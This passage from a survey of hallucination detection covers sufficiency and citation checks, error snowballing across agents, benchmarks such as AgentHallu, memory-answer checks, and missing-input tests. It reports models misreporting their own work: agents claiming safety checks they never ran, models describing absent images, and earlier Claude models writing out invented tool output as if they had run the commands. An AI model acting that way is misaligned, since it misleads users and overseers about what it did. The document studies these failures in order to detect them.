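Retrieved text can be true and on topic without answering the question. For "Where do peaches come from?", one result in CONFLICTS praises the peaches of a farm in Placerville, California. A response that repeats this praise is faithful to the retrieved text but doesn't answer the question, which was about where peaches originated.

Joren and colleagues propose a separate check for whether the context is sufficient, meaning that the information in it allows a plausible answer to the question. This check needs only the question and the context, so it can run before the generator writes a response and trigger another search, whereas a support check has to wait for the response. The two checks can give different results. A generator can produce an unsupported response from a sufficient context, and "the passages do not say" is a faithful response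 to an insufficient one.

The definition also covers ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. But a passage with a wrong answer also counts as sufficient, which is why Setiawan's instruction to decline if information was missing failed. No information appeared to be missing.

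Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the context was sufficient for 93% of 115 difficult examples. An entailment model was correct for 83%, even though it was given the reference answer. Blocking every response when the context is insufficient would still be too strict for many uses, since the leading models of 2024 answered correctly in 35% to 62% of such cases. Some of these answers may have come from what the models learned in training. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the sufficiency judgement with the model's confidence, which raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2% to 10%.

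Context can also cover only part of a question. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether a visa applicant must pay a health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free and whether it covers the family. The supplied text states that the applicant must pay and that family members have the same entitlement, but not what the payment buys. A generator could easily answer that healthcare is free for everyone.

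Across 30 such cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the parts that the text did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Adding a one-sentence instruction to use only the supplied text and to say when it did not cover something reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. The instruction works far better here than in Setiawan's test because here the information is missing from the supplied text.

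Most of the remaining errors were exaggerations. For example, the text stated that many job websites prohibit bots, but a model answered the user's question with an unqualified "no". A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found additions of this kind in 17% of the covered parts for Claude and 19% for Llama, even with the extra instruction.

A support check can give a model a low score for correctly declining to answer. Mohammadi tested RAGAS, a widely used tool that scores a response by the share of its statements that the context supports. RAGAS counted "I don't have that information" as unsupported because the context does not contain that sentence. All 20 responses in the test scored below the maximum, including the five that Mohammadi had judged free of unsupported claims.

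Other metrics have the opposite fault of rewarding responses that state very little. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) corrects for this by combining faithfulness with coverage of the relevant facts, using Formula 1 racing data in which all of those facts are known for each decision. A checker for ordinary documents rarely has a complete list of relevant facts, but it can at least treat a refusal as a separate outcome and use the sufficiency check to decide whether the refusal was justified.

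### Support from a passage other than the one cited

A whole-context check accepts support for a claim from any retrieved passage, while a citation check accepts it only from the passages that the response cites for that claim. The following table applies both checks to sentences about the Forth bridges, where passage 1 covers the railway bridge and passage 2 the road bridge.

| Sentence | Cites | Whole-context check | Citation check |
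|---|---|---|---|
| The Forth Bridge opened in 1890. | Passage 1 | Pass | Pass |
| The Forth Bridge opened in 1890. | Passage 2 | Pass | Fail |
| The Forth Road Bridge opened 74 years after the Forth Bridge. | Both | Pass | Pass only if the checker reads the two together |
| The Forth Bridge opened in 1964. | Passage 2 | Fail | Fail |

The second sentence needs a new citation and the fourth needs a new date, but a citation check alone gives the same result for both. Running both checks distinguishes the two errors. The choice of rule also affects published error rates, as in the two studies of Google's AI Overviews.

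When passages conflict, a citation check can accept a claim that a whole-context check would reject. If a response gives a visitor centre's closing time as four o'clock and cites an old page that supports it, the claim passes the citation check even though a newer page in the context contradicts it.

Even a perfect citation score does not show that a system cited the best sources. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) counts a claim as supported if an entailment model gives it a probability of at least 0.5 based on the cited source. A system can therefore score well by accurately reporting sources that are irrelevant to the question. To correct for this, the paper also measures citation recall, the share of the reference sources that the system cites, and multiplies the two:

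trustworthy coverage = faithfulness × citation recall

Suppose a question has five reference sources, the search finds four, and the response cites two of them. Citation recall is 2/5, or 0.40. If the cited sources support 90% of the claims that cite them, trustworthy coverage is 0.40 multiplied by 0.90, or 0.36. Splitting recall by stage also shows where sources were lost, since the search found 80% of the reference sources and the generator cited half of those.

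Comparing an answer's wording with a reference answer cannot replace either check. In a test on scientific questions, *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) found that leading models without constraints generally scored higher on text similarity, but did so by drawing on memory instead of the retrieved papers.

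## Detection in agents that use code, tools and memory

An agent is a language model that works in steps. At each step it chooses and calls a tool, such as a search engine or a command line, then reads the result. A coding agent might open a file, change a function, run the tests and report to the developer. The full record of these steps is called a trajectory.

An agent's context mixes files, command output and notes that the agent stored earlier. Much of the agent's correct output appears in none of these. If a developer asks for a function that sorts bookings by date, a detector that flags everything absent from the context will flag the whole function. The request therefore has to count as evidence too. New code is supported if it does what the developer asked and uses only methods that exist.

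An agent also writes part of its own context, so an unsupported statement at one step can become the evidence for the next. *Beyond Final Answers*, a May 2026 paper on industrial agents, therefore evaluates each step separately. The paper counts a step as containing a hallucination if it departs from the evidence available at that point, the required procedure or the agent's assigned role. For example, an agent has hallucinated if it reports finishing a safety check that does not appear in the trajectory.

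### How an invented note becomes evidence

Suppose someone asks an agent how much money is left for repairing a bridge. The budget file lists a total of £4 million but not how much the engineers have spent.

| Step | What the agent reads | What it writes | Does the text it read support this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The budget file | "Budget £4 million, spent so far £3 million" | Only the budget |
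| 2 | Its note from step 1 | "75% of the budget spent" | Yes |
| 3 | Both notes | "The repairs have used three-quarters of the budget, leaving £1 million" | Yes |

A detector given only the final answer and the two notes will pass the answer, which is the correct verdict for that context. The answer fails only when the detector compares it with the budget file. Checking each step against what the agent had just read would catch the error at step 1. Checking only the final answer would also catch it if the detector has the budget file and treats the agent's notes as claims that need support.

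In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied this effect in a chain of four agents that produces financial reports. The first agent extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes the report, and the fourth reviews it without seeing the filings. In their illustration, the first agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, although the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second uses the wrong number to calculate an 8.3% rise, the third attributes the rise to supply chain disruption, and the fourth approves the analysis as well structured.

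Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures in the first agent's output, most by 15% to 40%. GPT-4o, which did not have the filings either, detected 72.0% of the altered figures in the first agent's text and 50.9% in the final report. They conclude that each rewrite makes errors harder to detect.

Part of the fall may have occurred simply because some of the errors had disappeared. In a separate run with a different model and no checks, only 60.7% of the altered figures were still in the final report, and a judge cannot flag a figure that is no longer there. If a similar share remained in the first experiment, GPT-4o may have detected the remaining errors about as well at the end as at the start. The comparison is rough, because a percentage calculated from a wrong figure can stay in the report after the figure has gone.

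Without the filings, a judge can only assess whether a number looks plausible, and a 13% error in a large company's costs still does. Four other models checked the first agent's text in the same way. Depending on the model, they caught 71% to 98% of the altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of the altered dollar amounts.

Singh and Pawar also tested where to place a check. When software checked the numbers against reference values after every agent, 16.2% of the altered figures reached the final report, versus 58.4% when it checked only at the end. This comparison is unfair to the final check, which could report an error but had no later agent to correct it. A fairer test would have sent the report back for revision.

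The first of the three checks caught 75.4% of the altered figures, and all three together caught 76.9%, so nearly all the benefit came from checking the extracted numbers before other agents used them. Catching an error did not always lead to a correction, and in 87 of 266 cases a later agent dropped the wrong figure without putting in the right one. Singh and Pawar recommend a similar check before an agent saves anything to long-term memory, because the agent may read it in every later task.

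### Finding the step where an error began

A developer with a wrong final answer needs to know which step to fix. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, define the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would make the result right:

t* = min {t : the original result is wrong, and the result after correcting step t is right}

In the budget example, this is step 1. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) uses the same rule to identify which agent is at fault when several work together.

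The AgentHallu dataset has 693 trajectories from seven agent systems, averaging 7.6 steps each. In 443 of them, the agent gave a plausible but wrong answer. Annotators traced each error back to its origin, using suggestions from language models. Before discussing their differences, they agreed 98.9% of the time on whether a trajectory was faulty, but only 77.9% of the time on which step was responsible.

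Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right step in 41.1% of the faulty trajectories, the best result among 13 models given the whole trajectory at once. GPT-5 identified 32.7%, and random guessing would have identified 8.7%. These models date from 2025. Their scores are lower than they would be on ordinary failures, because Liu and colleagues first screened the trajectories with four judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, and removed every case on which all four agreed.

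Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate. The five commercial models averaged 11.6% on them, ranging from 3.9% to 19.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that models find it hard to track the state of the files and systems that the tools change. Another likely reason is that some of these errors are missing tool calls, which leave nothing in the trajectory to point to.

AgentHallu uses "hallucination" for any plausible but wrong result, including bad arithmetic and a badly chosen tool. Its scores therefore measure how well models diagnose failures in general, and only partly how well they recognise unsupported claims.

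GPT-5's accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7% when it had to judge each step of a trajectory before seeing the next, but the number of tokens more than tripled. With the ordinary prompt, it located 40.3% of the errors in trajectories of up to five steps, but only 23.9% in those of eleven or more. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since a longer trajectory has more steps to choose from.

Newer work suggests that more than one step can be responsible for a failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 95 failed runs and finds that in 26 of them, a second, independent fault contributed to the failure. Correcting the earliest fault might not have rescued those runs, in which case the definition above would pick a later step or none. *FALAT* (2026) handles this by looking for the smallest set of steps whose correction would make the run succeed. It also maps which steps depend on which,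 to separate the origin of an error from the steps that only passed it on.

In the 95 failed runs, an error typically passed through five recorded stages before it became visible. Invented facts became visible after a median of five steps and misread tool results after 8.5, although the second figure is based on only ten cases. In 90% of the failed runs of Magentic-One, a system of cooperating agents, the trajectory already contained evidence against the error, but the agents had not used it. A detector that compared each new claim with everything the tools had returned so far might have caught many of these errors early.

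### A benchmark for code and tool output

Most of the detectors described earlier were trained on prose. Kovács and colleagues built the *Beyond Document Grounding* benchmark, published in July 2026, to train and test a detector on other material. It has 74,285 new examples, half of them with errors, drawn from code, tool output, research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia pages.

The 18,524 code examples are based on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software and the developers' fixes. Each example has a short request, the relevant files as they were before the fix, and an answer. The correct answer is the developers' fix, presented as a whole function, a changed fragment or an instruction such as "in this file, replace X with Y".

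Kovács and colleagues created each faulty answer by asking a language model, Gemma 4 31B, for a small replacement and applying it with software, so they knew the exact position of every error. In one example, the code calls `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, which is not a real function, and the label covers only `set_active_device`. The software rejected an edit if it changed too much of the answer, contained a giveaway word such as "incorrect", or introduced a supposedly invented name that already occurred in the evidence. About half of the attempts on code passed these checks.

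There are three types of error, illustrated here with the request to sort bookings by date:

- **Contradiction** is a wrong value, field or condition, such as sorting by name. It accounts for 4,719 of the faulty code examples.
- **Unsupported addition** is behaviour that nobody requested, such as deleting old bookings as well (2,274 examples).
- **Fabricated reference** is a method, argument or other name that does not exist (2,275 examples).

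For code, a detector can mostly recognise the first two from the request. For fabricated references, it needs a way to check which names exist, because a correct fix often calls a method defined in another file or an outside library. Without those definitions, a real method looks the same as an invented one. Kovács and colleagues therefore added the missing definitions from the version of the repository that existed at the time, and descriptions of library functions from a documentation index called Context7.

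The code test set comes from 12 repositories that are not in the training data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged doubtful labels, and the researchers settled the disputed cases by checking the original code. They upheld 41 of 44 disputed errors and dropped three because the supposed error matched the original. The final test set has 2,015 examples, of which 50.3% contain an error.

Their best detector, LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B, is the two-billion-parameter generative model described in the section on marking spans. It can read inputs of up to 32,768 tokens. The table shows the results on code.

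| Detector | Span precision | Span recall | Span-F1 | Answer-level F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Encoder trained on the same data | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, adapted prompt | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-120b, adapted prompt | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| MiniCheck-7B | – | – | – | 0.67 |
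| HHEM-2.1-Open | – | – | – | 0.63 |
| Flagging every answer | – | – | – | 0.67 |

MiniCheck had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.50. Flagging every answer gives the same result on a set where half the answers are faulty, so MiniCheck did not distinguish faulty answers from correct ones. HHEM was no better, flagging 86% of the faulty answers and about the same share of the correct ones. The answer-level scores of LettuceDetect-large and the prompted judges are also close to the baseline of flagging every answer, although each looks respectable on its own.

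These detectors look for a source that states the claim, so they can wrongly flag newly written code, which no source states. The judges also often marked correct new lines as fabricated. Their standard prompt probably encouraged this by defining a hallucination as any part of the answer that the context does not support. But adapting the prompt to code raised Nemotron's span-F1 only from 0.19 to 0.22, so the wording was at most part of the problem. Both judges are open models. Kovács and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models of 2026, which might do much better.

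Answers based on tool output report things such as a failed test or the result of a file search, and typical errors are a wrong file name, count or version number. On these answers, LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B had a span-F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.33 for gpt-oss-120b with the standard prompt. The gap was much smaller on Wikipedia pages, at 0.82 against 0.66, so prompted judges seem to have the most trouble with evidence that looks least like prose.

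### What the injected errors leave out

LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B had an advantage over the judges because Gemma injected the errors into both the detector's training code and the test code. The detector may have learned what kinds of name Gemma tends to invent, which the judges had no chance to do. Rerunning the detector without the context, as Chundru and Biswas did with HaluEval, would show how much this matters, but Kovács and colleagues do not report such a test. The detector's span-F1 of 0.57 on RAGTruth's organic errors is somewhat reassuring, but it had also trained on RAGTruth, which contains no agent-written code.

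Injected errors are also small. A faulty code example has just under two marked spans on average, and the rest of the answer is a working fix. A real agent can misunderstand the request and write a whole function on the wrong assumption, which leaves no short phrase to mark. Kovács and colleagues point out that a test set in which half the examples are faulty does not show how often agents make mistakes. Human reviewers checked only the code test set, so the labels for tool output rely on automatic checks.

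Developers can also check code by running it. A call to an invented method usually causes an error when the program reaches it. Code that sorts by the wrong field may run without an error, so a detector that compares the code with the request is most useful for mistakes of that kind.

### Answers from long-term memory

Some agents keep notes on past conversations and consult them when a user asks a question weeks later. Parchiev and colleagues used their SIRIN toolkit to add two checks to one such system, SimpleMem. Before the model generates an answer, the first check tests whether the retrieved notes contain enough information. Afterwards, the second tests whether the notes support the answer. In the experiment, the system declined to answer if either check failed.

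Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote all the answers, and the questions came from LongMemEval, a memory benchmark. The checks used either GPT-5.4-mini as a judge or probes on Qwen's hidden states. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the two before them.

| Checks | Questions declined | Accuracy on answers given | Right answers per 100 questions | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
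| None | 0% | 62.4% | 62 | 38 |
| Enough information, judge | 21.2% | 72.5% | 57 | 22 |
| Support for the answer, judge | 20.0% | 68.8% | 55 | 25 |
| Both, judge | 35.9% | 79.3% | 51 | 13 |
| Both, probes | 33.0% | 76.8% | 51 | 16 |

With both checks and the judge, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 79.3%, and the share of unfaithful answers fell from 20.2% to 9.8%. However, the system declined 35.9% of questions, and the higher accuracy covers only the questions it answered. A system could reach 100% by answering only the easiest questions. Per 100 questions, the checks prevented about 24 wrong answers but also about 12 right ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile for questions about medication, but perhaps not for film recommendations.

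The checks were better than chance at blocking wrong answers. Only about a third of the answers they blocked would have been right, compared with 62.4% of all answers. They still fell well short of a perfect checker, which would have reached 97% accuracy by declining the same number of questions.

Two details of the experiment favour the checks. Parchiev and colleagues set the cut-off after seeing the scores for all the test questions, so that each check declined about a fifth of them. Anyone using a check in practice would have to set the cut-off in advance. They also measured unfaithfulness with the labels used to train the probe, which mainly favours the probe.

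They addressed the second point by repeating the experiment with two other memory systems and using an independent judge, Claude Sonnet 5, to measure unfaithfulness. The results below are with both checks and GPT-5.4-mini.

| Memory system | Accuracy on answers given | Unfaithful answers | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 37.8% to 51.0% | 35.1% to 28.7% | 38.0% |
| LightMem | 50.2% to 64.5% | 33.1% to 22.1% | 36.4% |

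The gains in accuracy persisted, but the share of unfaithful answers fell by only about a fifth on Mem0 and a third on LightMem, compared with about half in the first experiment. On Mem0, the support check alone reduced this share more than both checks together, lowering it to 23.2%.

Both checks rely on the stored notes, which condense what the user said. If the user mentioned that they might move to Fife and the note records that they are moving, an answer that repeats the note will pass. Catching this error requires comparing the note with the original conversation, preferably when the system saves the note.

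### Files and images that never arrived

When an upload fails, a tool returns an error, or a user forgets to attach a file, some models describe the missing material as if they had it. Every detail in such a description is an unsupported addition, however plausible it sounds.

OpenAI tests for this by deleting all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and by making a model's browsing tool return errors. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, a report on the model's safety, gives results for o3 and GPT-5. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) adds results for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The table shows the failure rate for the reasoning version of each model.

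| Model | Missing images | Broken browsing tool |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 9% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% or 89% | 9% |

The first report counts responses to missing images that a grader classified as deceptive, while the second describes counting attempts to answer. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 may therefore be partly due to this difference in what was counted.

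OpenAI had trained GPT-5 for these situations by disabling tools or removing part of a request, then rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do the task. This probably explains the large improvement over o3, but it also means the test resembled the training.

GPT-5.2 attempted an answer 89% of the time when the prompt set strict output rules, such as allowing only an integer, and 54% of the time when the rules were lenient. OpenAI explains that the model prioritised the formatting rule over declining to answer. This explains the gap, but not the rise from 34% to 54% under lenient rules. Anyone who needs a fixed format can avoid the conflict by including a value that means "input missing".

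In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from questions in 20 categories, from medical scans to everyday photographs. The models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described the absent images more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions of the kind common in benchmarks raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

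When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from medical images that did not exist, it reported disease more often than a normal result. Its diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment, so a failed upload could send a healthy person to hospital.

A correct answer does not prove that the model had the image either. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy, because the questions contained enough clues for a good guess.

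More recent models do better on some of these tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that when a request needed a tool the model did not have, Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything 84.8% of the time, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. When an attachment was missing or a template had blanks, Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything 93.8% of the time.

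Earlier Claude models often wrote out a command and a result as if they had run it. Because the invented result looks like tool output, it can mislead readers, and a detector that takes its evidence from the text of the conversation may accept it and pass every claim based on it. The detector should take its evidence from the log kept by the software that runs the tools, since the model cannot add a result to that log by writing one. The same software can confirm that an image has arrived before asking a model to describe it.
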